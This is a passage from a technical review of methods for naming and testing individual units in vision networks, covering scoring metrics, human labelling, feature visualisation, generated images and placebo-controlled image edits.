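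Bau and colleagues note that their method gives a low score to any unit whose concept is missing from the Broden dataset. A low score on every label in a list therefore shows that none of those labels fits the unit, but the unit may still have a function that could be described.

If the unit called a lamp detector actually responds to some other shape that lamps often have, then "lamp detector" is the wrong name, as Gale and colleagues said. Anyone who defends the unit on these grounds has to give the better name and score the unit against it on new images. Otherwise no result could ever count against the unit, since there is always another untested concept. The evidence from AlexNet is strong against detectors of whole ImageNet categories, but much weaker against detectors of parts, textures or broader groups such as dogs.

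### Testing the scores

Researchers have often picked a score without explaining why. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores, including those used by 19 earlier evaluation methods. Their framework reduces an evaluation to two lists, the unit's activations and the concept's labels, with one entry per image or position. A score is a function of the two lists. The framework covers methods that seem very different. For example, asking people about the most activating images amounts to measuring positive predictive value, while Network Dissection amounts to measuring IoU. Studies also differ in where the labels come from, whether each entry stands for an image or a smaller piece of it, and which images they use. Oikarinen and colleagues add that a name should be scored on different images from those used to find it.

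Suppose a unit is tested on six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right name is "pet". Positive predictive value is 1 for "pet" but also for "animal", because every picture the unit fires on shows an animal. The hit rate is 1 for "pet" but also for "dog" and "cat", because the unit fires on every dog and every cat. Only IoU is highest for "pet" alone, at 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

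Two general tests follow from this example. The missing-labels test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to randomly chosen images until there are twice as many, which imitates a name that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Applied to the unit in the first table, they give these averages:

| Score | Original labels | Half deleted | Number doubled |
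|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.475 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.154 | 0.077 | 0.162 |
| Informedness | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.425 |
| IoU | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Correlation | 0.360 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Removing half the labels doesn't change the hit rate and barely changes informedness. Adding 100 false labels slightly raises positive predictive value. IoU and correlation fall in both tests.

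Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. They put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. Five did:

- correlation
- cosine similarity, which is correlation without subtracting the averages
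- IoU
- F1-score, which always ranks names in the same order as IoU
- AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall

Accuracy failed both tests. Positive predictive value failed the extra-labels test, and the hit rate failed the missing-labels test. AUC failed the missing-labels test when the activation was used to predict the label, and the extra-labels test when the label was used to predict whether the unit fires. Two other scores gave inconclusive results, including AUPRC when the activation was used to predict the label.

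Random deletions are an artificial way to make a name too narrow, so the researchers repeated the tests on one vision model with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The same five scores passed.

### Why rare concepts break accuracy and AUC

Most of the failures occur because some scores count as correct every image that lacks the concept and doesn't activate the unit. When a concept is rare, nearly all images are of this kind. In the first table, a unit that never fired would have an accuracy of 0.99, higher than the 0.9495 of the unit that finds 90 of the 100 examples.

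Suppose a share s of the images contain the concept and a perfect unit fires on exactly those images. The missing-labels test deletes half of the concept's labels, so the unit is scored as wrong on s/2 of the images and its accuracy falls by s/2. That is a fall of 0.05 for a concept in 10% of images, but only 0.0005 for a concept in 0.1% of images, which is too small to count.

For AUC, the calculation takes one more step. The unit still fires on every image that has kept its label, so the hit rate stays at 1. The images that lost their labels now count as false alarms, but they join a large group of images without the concept. The false-alarm rate is therefore only (s/2) / (1 − s/2), and AUC falls by half of that:

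fall in AUC = s / (2(2 − s))

This comes to 0.026 for a concept in 10% of images, 0.0025 for one in 1% and 0.00025 for one in 0.1%. IoU avoids this problem because it leaves out images where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 however rare the concept is.

The same weakness affects informedness, Gale and colleagues' main summary of a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues tested an equivalent measure, the average of the hit rate and the share of images without the concept to which the unit does not respond. This average equals informedness plus one, divided by two, and it failed the missing-labels test. Informedness can therefore make a unit look too good when its name is too narrow, so this flaw can't explain the poor results for AlexNet. The flaw is a reason to report positive predictive value alongside informedness.

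Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement, so scores that pass still need further evaluation. They also checked whether each score ranked the right names above wrong ones for units with known functions, mostly the final outputs of classifiers. Correlation did best on average, with 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87 and AUPRC with 0.84. IoU and F1-score reached 0.81, perhaps because reducing activations to on or off loses information. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one model, which doesn't change what the units respond to, the result for cosine similarity fell below 0.05. Correlation was unaffected, so it is the safer choice. The researchers caution that hidden units may differ from final outputs.

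None of these scores can separate a concept from a confound if the two always occur together in the images, because their labels would be identical.

### Labelling enough images

Most studies with human raters have looked only at the images that activate the unit most strongly, because this is cheap. A score such as correlation also needs labels for images that don't activate the unit. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that labelling a whole data set for one unit and one name would cost about $600 with three raters per image. A small random sample doesn't solve this for a rare concept, because it may contain no examples.

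A popular compromise is to take half the sample from the most activating images and half at random. Correlation fails the extra-labels test on such a sample because the strongly activating images count for far too much. To correct this, researchers can weight each image by its probability of selection under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability of selection. An image that was 50 times as likely to be selected as under uniform sampling then counts for one fiftieth. This lets them choose the most informative images and still estimate the score for the whole data set. Oikarinen and colleagues favoured images that had an unusual activation and for which an image-and-text model that takes little compute predicted the concept. They needed about 30 times fewer labels than with uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

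Labelling errors are harder to deal with. On five units with clear concepts such as "lizard", the hired raters disagreed with the data set's own labels 13% of the time. In the example of 10,000 images, a single rater with that error rate would correctly label 87 of the 100 images that contain the concept, but would also wrongly label 1,287 of the 9,900 that don't. Against these labels, a unit that fired on exactly the right 100 images would get an IoU of only 0.063.

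A majority vote among three raters can be unreliable when the concept is rare. Suppose that 1% of images contain the concept and that the raters' errors are independent. If two of the three say that an image contains it, a majority vote accepts the label, but by Bayes' rule the probability that they are right is only 6%. If all three say so, the probability is 75%. The researchers therefore used these probabilities as labels instead of votes, in some versions starting from a model's estimate for each image rather than a fixed 1%. This cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. The method can't correct a mistake that most raters share, such as overlooking the same faint curve, because it treats their errors as independent.

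## Testing with optimised, drawn and generated images

An experimenter who makes the test images can separate a concept from a confound that appears with it in photographs, for example by drawing a curve that isn't the rim of a clock. The experimenter can optimise an image to make the unit fire, draw the concept with a program, or use a text-to-image model to generate pictures from a written label.

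### Optimised images

Feature visualisation treats the unit's activation as a quantity to maximise. If a(x) is the activation on image x, the procedure searches for the image with the highest value of

a(x) − λR(x)

R(x) is a penalty for pictures that look like noise, and λ sets its weight. The procedure starts from random noise, works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value slightly would improve the total, changes all the pixels a little accordingly, and repeats. For a whole channel, a(x) is usually the average over the grid. Researchers can also optimise several images together and add the reward for variety that revealed the different functions of 4e:55. For the curve units in 3b, this still produced only curves, which Olah's group took as strong evidence that these units aren't polysemantic.

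The method is appealing because only the network's weights and the penalty guide the search. Clock hands appear alongside curved rims in photographs, but they should appear in an optimised image only if they raise the activation themselves. The group therefore counts these images as evidence of causality.

Optimising an image finds only what activates a unit most strongly. Suppose that c measures how clear a curve is and t how much of some texture the picture contains, both from 0 to 1, and that a unit computes the larger of 10c and 4t. The optimised image will show a perfect curve and no texture, because texture adds nothing once the curve is there. Now suppose that c is 1 in one photograph in 1,000, t is 1 in one in five, and both are otherwise 0. Curves then contribute 0.01 to the unit's average activation and texture about 0.8, so the unit mostly responds to texture. Rewarding variety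 among several optimised images might not reveal this, since texture alone never raises the activation above 4, while a curve can raise it to 10.

Optimised images can help people predict a unit's response to photographs, but example photographs can help more. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images optimised to activate an InceptionV1 channel and nine optimised to minimise its activation. Participants then chose which of two photographs activated the channel more. Ten people were right 82% of the time with optimised images, 92% with photographs as reference images, and close to 50% with no reference images. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than novices,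 and channels chosen for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

Optimised images were therefore informative, but less so than the photographs they were supposed to improve on. Photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units respond to natural images. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict responses, but a participant who matches one clock with another gets the right answer without knowing whether the rim or the hands matter. The experiment doesn't measure how well either kind of image separates the feature that causes a response from the features that appear with it. It also used only the extremes of each channel's activation range, where Zimmermann and colleagues later found the task easiest.

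A more serious criticism came from Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They started with an existing feather unit F and doughnut unit D, and added a small classifier E that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image. If k is a very large constant, their circuit amounts to

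B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

On a photograph, the classifier's output E is 1, which forces B to zero, so the new unit A equals F. During optimisation E is 0, which forces C to zero, so A equals D. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Its task is easy because the optimiser starts from noise and never produces anything much like a photograph. With such circuits in the last layer of InceptionV1, the researchers could shuffle the units' visualisations arbitrarily, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also used a variant of the circuit to make units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

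Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that exact circuit, which Geirhos and colleagues offer as a proof of concept. But the circuit raises the possibility that optimised images and photographs activate a unit by different routes. To look for this in an unaltered InceptionV1, they optimised an image for each class in the last layer and compared the activations it produced with those produced by photographs, layer by layer. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored about 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third.

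Geirhos and colleagues tested only the last layer. Their result is good evidence against relying on visualisations of late units, but weaker evidence about 3b:379, which has only a few convolutions before it and therefore less room for separate routes.

They also proved a limit on how well you can predict a function from its extremes. Suppose you know which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If you guess the midpoint of the two activations for every other image, you are never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other method that uses only this information can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another possible unit that has the same extremes but behaves differently in between. For example, a unit that computes 10c has the same peak as the imaginary unit above, which computes the larger of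 10c and 4t. A better guarantee is possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. But the theorem concerns the worst error on any possible input, including noise that no camera would record, so it doesn't show how often the extremes are misleading for real units.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples, but not to confirm a claim about it. The curve researchers had already written that nothing replaces looking at real images, so there is broad agreement on practice, and the dispute is about causality. An optimised curve shows that some curve-like pattern can drive the unit, but the image may also contain other details that increase the unit's activation. For example, the curve units' visualisations have small lines perpendicular to the curve, and the curve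 researchers have several explanations for them but don't clearly favour one.

### Drawn images

Drawn images can test a unit without using an optimiser. Olah's group wrote a program that draws curves of any orientation and curvature, and recorded how the curve units responded to each combination. The best drawings raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. They also resembled the curve in the unit's feature visualisation, so two different methods gave similar results. Since a bare arc has no clock hands or numerals, it is hard to argue that the unit needs a clock.

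The program could also change one property at a time. The units kept responding when the group changed the colour, filled in the shape or varied the radius over a wide range. They were much more selective about orientation, though less so for tight curves. The group explains that a tighter arc covers more orientations, from none in a straight line to all of them in a circle, and so is more likely to include the preferred one.

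These results support generality, but a unit that responded to any shape with roughly the right orientation could produce many of them. Curve units do respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. The group therefore tested angles, two straight lines meeting at a corner, which share most of a curve's properties but lack its curvature. The units responded when either line ran along the tangent of the preferred curve, and most strongly when the angle as a whole was most like that curve. The group then rounded the corner in stages until the angle became an arc, and the strongest response increased at each stage.

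If the units had detected corners, the response would have fallen as the corner disappeared. If a single straight edge had been enough, rounding would have made little difference. The steady increase in response supports the name "curve detector", as long as the name allows for weaker responses to parts of a curve. For a supposed dog-head detector, useful near misses might include a cat's head, a dog's body and a patch of dog fur, because each would test a different alternative name.

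Another test compared the ten curve units of 3b. The group took photographs that strongly activated one unit, rotated them through the full circle and recorded the responses of all ten. The result is called a joint tuning curve. Each unit had a roughly bell-shaped response centred on its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped firing another started. Rotation leaves the colours, brightness and contents of a photograph almost unchanged, so the shift from one unit to the next must be due to something oriented. The test doesn't show that this is the curve, since shading and neighbouring edges rotate too, but the drawings rule out many of those alternatives. The units also covered the circle unevenly, with two large gaps that the group attributes partly to separate units that respond to curves in two orientations and help to fill them.

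Drawings can mislead when the experimenter doesn't think of the right shape. Unit 4a:406, in the next layer, looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Dataset examples suggested instead that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The group now thinks of it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, which tests with flat arcs alone would not have shown.

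A barely visible change in orientation or curvature could also shift a curve unit's activation by several standard deviations, and the group expects that changes to individual pixels could shift it even more. The response of 24 standard deviations is therefore a best case from a large grid of drawings, and a slightly different curve might produce a much weaker one. An experimenter who tests a single drawing could get a strong or a weak response by accident. It is safer to choose many drawings before seeing the activations and report the whole distribution of responses.

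### Images generated from a label

A short program can draw an arc but not a convincing dog's head. For concepts as complex as a dog's head, researchers use text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise in a compressed image format and removes the noise in steps, guided at each step by an encoding of the text. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. Different starting noise gives different pictures for the same text, so an experimenter can produce a new test set for any label.

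CoSy, which Kopf, Bommer and colleagues published in 2024, uses such pictures to evaluate labels that other methods have proposed. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, follow its approach with two scores. One is

mean activation on the generated pictures / highest activation on the probing dataset

For example, if the pictures average 12 and the highest activation on any photograph is 40, the score is 0.30. The other score is AUC, which here is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does. Both scores can be high even when the label is too narrow. If a unit fires for all dogs, pictures of beagles will score as well as pictures of dogs in general, and the test won't show that the unit also fires for other breeds. Oikarinen and colleagues' missing-labels test showed the same weakness in AUC.

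MAIA, an agent that Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in the same year, runs a series of experiments instead of one fixed test. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) say in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that it combines software tools on its own to investigate a unit in repeated rounds. Such an agent could test poodles after the beagles, and then wolves. But Bouanani and colleagues include MAIA among the methods that form hypotheses almost entirely from strongly activating images, so its first hypothesis can be wrong for the same reasons as a person's.

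Ji and colleagues propose their own method, which goes from a unit to a tested label in these steps:

1. Keep only units whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median, on the grounds that the others have no clear preference.
2. Take a unit's 20 most activating images, crop them to the active region and group similar crops together.
3. Use an image-and-text model to pick the two best labels for each group from a fixed list.
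4. Generate pictures of each label and find the share that activate the unit more than 99% of photographs do.

The share in step 4, which they call the activation rate, is a hit rate with a threshold that only 1% of random photographs would pass. For unit 162 in ResNet-18, the label "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, although both labels came from strongly activating images. The test clearly favours the first label, but the second still did far better than chance, perhaps because many of the pictures of beards also contained something like a curly coat.

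Across ResNet-50, the method reached an average activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods. Part of that gap comes from discarding labels. Ji and colleagues calculate the average rate, drop every label below it and average the rest. If three labels have rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, this raises the average from 0.6 to 0.8 without improving any label. Without the verification step, their method scored 72.87%, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with 57.91%. Filtering makes sense for producing a list of reliable labels, but the remaining labels should then be tested on new images.

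### A snowy-mountain unit

Concept Induction uses a similar test with pictures from the web instead of a generator. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied it to 64 units near the end of InceptionV3, another convolutional classifier, which they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. For each unit, they collected the images with at least 80% of its maximum activation and those with at most 20%. A program then combined the images' object labels with a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia and looked for a description that fitted the first set but not the second. Its score, called coverage, is

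(strong images that fit + weak images that don't fit) / all images in both sets

The researchers searched Google Images for each description and confirmed a unit's label if the unit fired on at least 80% of the target pictures. They confirmed the labels of 32 of the 64 units. On a further set of pictures, 29 of those 32 units responded significantly more to their own concept than to others.

Unit 0, labelled "snowy mountain", fired on 95% of the target pictures and had a non-target figure of 52.57%. The paper's definition of the non-target figure is confusing because it refers to a different unit's response to the same pictures. The results make more sense if the figure describes the unit's own response to pictures of other things. In the further test, the median non-target activation was above zero for every confirmed unit with a non-target figure above 50%, and exactly zero for every confirmed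 unit below 50%. This fits if the figure is a false-alarm rate, meaning the share of other pictures that produce a positive activation.

If any activation above zero counts as a detection, the informedness of unit 0 is only about 0.42. If one picture in ten showed a snowy mountain, about 17% of the unit's firings would be correct. The rule for confirming a label ignores false alarms, so it also accepted a "fence" unit that fired on 98.75% of target pictures and 77.85% of the others. A threshold well above zero would remove many of unit 0's false alarms, because its median activation in the further test was 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for other pictures. The evidence supports a strong preference for snowy mountains, but not the claim that any activation above zero means one is present.

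### Why labels come out incomplete

A label can pass these tests and still name the wrong part of the picture. Bouanani and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder direction for which nearly all of the most activating photographs contain spiders. Methods that used only those photographs produced the labels "spider" and "garden spider", but generated pictures of spiders activated the direction only weakly, while pictures of spider webs activated it strongly. One of its top photographs also showed a web with no spider.

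An image-and-text model that receives only activating photographs cannot determine which of their shared properties matters, so it tends to name the most conspicuous one. Generated images have a related problem, because a text-to-image model trained on pictures in which spiders often sit on webs may add a web that the prompt didn't mention. The confound then reappears in the test. A failure like that of "spider" is informative, but a success could come from something the generator added.

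Contrastive Semantic Projection tries to correct the label before the test. For each activating photograph, it finds the most similar photograph that activates the unit less than average. An image-and-text model converts both into lists of numbers of length 1, p for the activating photograph and n for its partner, and the method calculates

v = p − γ(p·n)n

where p·n measures their similarity and γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the shared content to remove. Suppose that p is 0.6 web and 0.8 spider, that n is pure spider, and that the two concepts are perpendicular. Before the subtraction, "spider" fits better than "web". With γ = 1, the result is 0.6 web and no spider, so "web" wins. With γ = 0.5, 0.4 of the spider remains.

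Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 units from each of four models. With full subtraction and a standard list of labels, generated pictures for their contrastive method reached 57% of the maximum activation on one set of sparse autoencoder directions, compared with 53% for CLIP-Dissect. The gain was similarly modest for ResNet-50, at 34% compared with 31%. On real photographs, Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations did better. The correlation between label and activation averaged 27.6% across the models, compared with 24.2% for the contrastive method. This fits how the methods work, since linear explanations use the whole activation range while the contrastive method starts from the top images.

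Showing an image-and-text model both sets of photographs also made its suggestions more specific. Its 600 suggestions included 529 different labels on average, compared with 390 when it saw only the activating photographs. One unit's activating photographs showed women in various settings, while the contrasting photographs mostly showed men. When the model saw both sets, it consistently suggested labels about women.

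Subtraction can also remove the right answer. One direction responded to elephants, and the contrasting photographs showed other animals in the same habitat. The method removed so much of what the animals had in common that it produced the label "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5 it produced "African elephant". The problem was worse for a network that classifies skin lesions, where the activating and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96 and full subtraction scored below CLIP-Dissect. Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable generator for lesions, so they could only compare the labels with real images, using a dermatology model to measure how well each label fitted.

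### Real and generated images compared

All tests with generated images depend on a unit responding to a generated snowy mountain much as it does to a photographed one. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) checked this in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, using 793 photographs of scenes. They retrained the InceptionV3 network and repeated Concept Induction, which this time confirmed 25 of the 64 units. For each photograph, they then generated one picture from a list of its objects and another from the list and the photograph together. They also compressed or blurred the original photographs to see whether poor image quality could explain any difference.

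The fairest comparison uses confirmed units whose label matches an object in the photograph, and leaves out cases in which either image produced no activation:

| Altered or generated version | Cases in which the original photograph activated a matching unit more | Units with a lower average activation, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from the object list | 65.7% | 42 |
| Generated from the list and photograph | 74.0% | 53 |
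| JPEG compression | 47.8% | 12 |
| Mild blur | 50.8% | 22 |
| Medium blur | 57.1% | 37 |

If the two kinds of image had the same effect, about half the cases and half the units would favour the original by chance. Generated pictures did clearly worse than this chance level, and worse than compressed or mildly blurred photographs. Medium blur had a similar but smaller effect, so lost detail may explain part of the difference.

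Sen Sarma and colleagues also counted the units that reached 80% of their maximum on a photograph, then checked how many of the same units did so on the generated version. The average number of units fell from 0.803 per photograph to 0.057 per picture generated from the list. This fall is less dramatic than it looks, because a unit close to its maximum on one image will usually respond less to almost any other. JPEG compression alone reduced the average to 0.480, although it had no general tendency to lower activations, so the compressed photographs are a better baseline than the originals.

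The prompt may have contributed too. The version printed in the paper is for a realistic photo of the scene's "interior", but half of the ten categories are outdoor scenes such as highways and snowy mountains. If the researchers used that wording throughout, some pictures may have shown the wrong thing. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt used with the photographs didn't include "interior" and the difference there was larger.

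The researchers repeated the comparison with another classifier, another set of photographs and a newer generator, FLUX. Photographs again activated matching units more than generated pictures did, in 69.2% of cases when the pictures were generated from the list alone and 57.2% when they were generated from the list and photograph. However, only 34 and 31 of the 64 units, respectively, had lower average activations for the generated pictures, about as many as expected by chance. The FLUX pictures seem to have weakened the response to the concepts they were supposed to show, without weakening activations in general.

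A unit's weak response to generated pictures is therefore ambiguous, because the label may be wrong or the generator may have left out whatever the unit responds to. CoSy's comparison with random photographs doesn't resolve this, since the photographs differ from the generated pictures in origin as well as content. An experimenter can generate pictures of near misses with the same model and settings, so that all the pictures share the generator's peculiarities. Real photographs of the concept can be tested separately. If they activate the unit and the generated pictures don't, the generator is a likely cause of the weak response, although the photographs may also contain a confound that the generator left out.

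## Adding the feature to a real image and removing it

Editing a photograph, unlike generating a whole picture, leaves most of it as the camera recorded it. The network then processes the same scene with and without the named concept, so any difference in activation must come from the edit. But an edit changes more than the concept. It can add edges, cover what was there before and alter other parts of the picture, and any of these could change the activation.

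### The paired estimate

To separate the concept from the editing, the experimenter makes two edited versions of each photograph. The test edit adds the concept. The placebo edit matches it in size and method but doesn't add the concept. For a supposed dog-head unit, the test edit might paste a dog's head onto a street scene, and the placebo edit a football of the same size in the same place. The estimate is

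net effect = mean change under the test edit − mean change under the placebo edit

Suppose the unit's average activation rises from 1.0 to 3.2 with the dog's head and from 1.0 to 1.6 with the football. The changes are 2.2 and 0.6, so the net effect is 1.6. Without the placebo, the experimenter would have overestimated the effect by more than a third. The same formula works for removal, where a detector of the concept should give a negative net effect.

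If both edits start from the same photographs, the original activations cancel out, and the net effect is the difference between the unit's average activations for the two edited versions. The original activations are still worth recording because they show how much the editing itself disturbs the unit.

Pairing also greatly reduces the number of photographs needed. Suppose activations vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 2, while the difference between the two edited versions of a photograph has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 photographs, the standard error of the net effect is 0.5/√100, or 0.05. An experimenter who compared separate groups of photographs with and without the concept would need about 3,200 in each group to get the same standard error.

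The subtraction assumes that the editing adds the same amount to the activation in both versions. This can fail when the network replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a unit's value before this step is −2, a pasted edge adds 1 and the concept adds 2. The test edit brings the value to 1 and the placebo brings it to −1, a difference of 2. After the network sets negative values to zero, the difference is only 1. Subtracting the values from before this step is therefore better.

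### A placebo test with inserted patches

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, ran a placebo-controlled insertion test on three ImageNet classifiers. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier's output, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. They compared patches that strongly activate the unit, patches that activate it least, and random patches with similarly abrupt edges, which served as the placebo. The last two columns below subtract the result for random patches:

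| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch | Net effect, most activating | Net effect, least activating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 | 1.20 | −1.74 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

In VGG19, the random patches lowered the average activation by 0.30, so a comparison with the unedited photographs would have underestimated the effect of the most activating patches. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the most activating patches appeared to lower the activation slightly, but random patches lowered it by about the same amount. The photographs were already the most activating ones available for each unit, which may have left little room for a further rise.

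The large negative effects show that some patterns suppress a unit. Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence. It can arise when a unit has a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the pattern and receives positive input from elsewhere. In ResNet-50, they found units that were activated by features of one dog breed, such as the Border collie, and suppressed by features of a similar breed, such as the Leonberger.

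Mu and Andreas's older method, which combines concepts with logical operators, can label a unit as responding to "not" some concept. Hesse and colleagues tested such labels by inserting the negated concepts, with random patches as the placebo. The VGG19 units with these labels had an average activation of 2.51 for the concepts and 2.53 for the random patches. The labels were correct in that the units' active regions didn't overlap with the concepts, but adding the concepts did not suppress the units.

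Suppression makes edits that swap one object for another hard to interpret. If an experimenter replaces a Border collie's snout with a Leonberger's, the activation may fall because the Border collie's snout is gone, because the Leonberger's suppresses it, or both. Replacing the snout with something neutral gives a clearer result.

### What each editing method leaves behind

Every way of editing a photograph leaves its own traces, so the placebo has to leave the same ones:

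| Method | What it can leave behind | Suitable placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-paste | Seams, mismatched lighting or scale, an unlikely setting | Paste an unrelated object of the same size in the same place |
| Masking | A blank region that may keep the object's outline | Blank out a region of the same shape elsewhere |
| Inpainting, which fills a region to match its surroundings | Blurred or implausible filling, and leftover shadows or reflections | Inpaint an unrelated object of similar size |
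| Generative counterfactual, in which a model redraws the image with one thing changed | Unintended changes anywhere in the picture | Have the same model change an unrelated object |

Cut-and-paste works best for small, self-contained objects, such as the side markers that researchers swap between chest radiographs. Masking is simple but risky for units that respond to shape, because a clock-shaped hole still has a curved rim. The mask's colour can matter too. Hesse and colleagues point out that black pixels can carry meaning in a natural image, so a black mask could itself change the activation.

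Inpainting and generative editing produce more natural pictures, but they may also remove a confound. Erasing a steam train, for example, might also erase the smoke and the rails. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes counterfactual methods that confine the change to a chosen region. This reduces unintended changes elsewhere, but the region may still contain more than the concept.

### Sufficiency and necessity

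Inserting a concept into an image tests whether it is sufficient to make the unit fire in that context, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. If pasting a dog's head into photographs of kitchens makes the unit fire, and pasting in a football doesn't, then the dog's head is sufficient in those photographs. If removing a dog's head from a picture stops the unit from firing, and removing a lamp doesn't, then the rest of the picture wasn't enough to make it fire.

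A unit can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a unit fires for a dog's head or a fur coat. Adding a dog's head to an image makes the unit fire, but removing one from a picture that also shows a fur coat has no effect. Another unit might fire only when an image contains both a wheel and a road. Removing the wheel from a street scene stops this unit from firing, but pasting a wheel into a picture of the sky doesn't make it fire.

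Erasing one object can also mislead an experimenter if the image contains others of the same kind, because the network's response may not change even though it depends on such objects. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves a classifier's prediction. In photographs with several objects of the same kind, the method kept only a few of them, since one was enough. The measured change also depends on how the experimenter summarises the grid. If three clocks give a unit peaks of 9, 8 and 8, erasing the clock with the highest peak lowers the maximum only to 8, while the average over the grid may fall by about a third.

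*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses removal to test necessity on a large scale. An image-and-text model lists the concepts in a photograph, a second model finds the pixels belonging to each, and a third inpaints them. A concept's importance is the resulting fall in the classifier's confidence in its original answer. On 15,380 images from Broden, ResNet50's confidence fell by 47% for the average concept and by 94% for the most important concept in each image.

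These figures probably overstate how much the concepts themselves matter. The percentages count any rise in confidence as zero, so if half the edits lowered confidence by 20% and half raised it by 20%, the average fall would be 10% instead of zero. The researchers also excluded only masks that covered at least 99% of the image, so some edits could have erased almost everything. To rule out artefacts, they compared the edited images with the originals as a collection and found a very small difference. But this comparison doesn't measure how the edits changed the classifier's answer on each image. Inpainting an equally large region elsewhere as a placebo would control for both the size of the region and the artefacts.

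Russo and colleagues also removed up to three influential concepts from each image. The accuracy of one model, CLIP ViT-B/16, fell from 69% to 23%, 11% and 7% with one, two and three concepts removed. The accuracy of SigLIP, a similar model, fell from 78% to 29%, 17% and 14%. Russo and colleagues suggest that SigLIP relies on more widely distributed evidence. For images of volleyball, the influential concepts included hair, smiling faces and youth. Erasing "youth" could well erase the players, in which case the result would be weak evidence about youth as a separate concept.

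### Removing the object named in a label

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, applied removal to hidden units after finding a label for each one. Their search works as follows:

1. Score the 1,000 ImageNet categories by how strongly their photographs activate the unit. Keep the best five, add five at random and score these ten again on generated pictures.
2. Show a language model the labels and their scores, and ask it for one new label.
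3. Generate five pictures of the new label and use their average activation as its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Ask the language model for a label that summarises the best three, score it, and return whichever label has the highest score.

For unit 1255 of a ResNet50 trained on scenes, the search started with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which got the highest score, 1.46. On average, the language model proposed the highest-scoring label for a quarter of the units. But Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the search tends to focus on the most promising idea and neglect others. If unit 1255 responds separately to pool tables, "weightlifting" describes only part of what it detects.

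The search selects labels for high activation on generated pictures, so its labels have an advantage in tests that use such pictures. They had an average AUC of 0.95 on CoSy's test, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. On real photographs, the average correlation between label and activation was only about 0.05, though this was still the best of the methods compared. Removing the feature is a more independent check because it starts with real photographs.

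Zaigrajew and colleagues selected photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes, that strongly activated units in ResNet50's final averaging layer. They used an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, to remove the object named by each unit's label. Removing a volcano brought the activation of unit 1564 close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for unit 549. Removing or altering a barometer also reduced the activation of the unit labelled "barometer".

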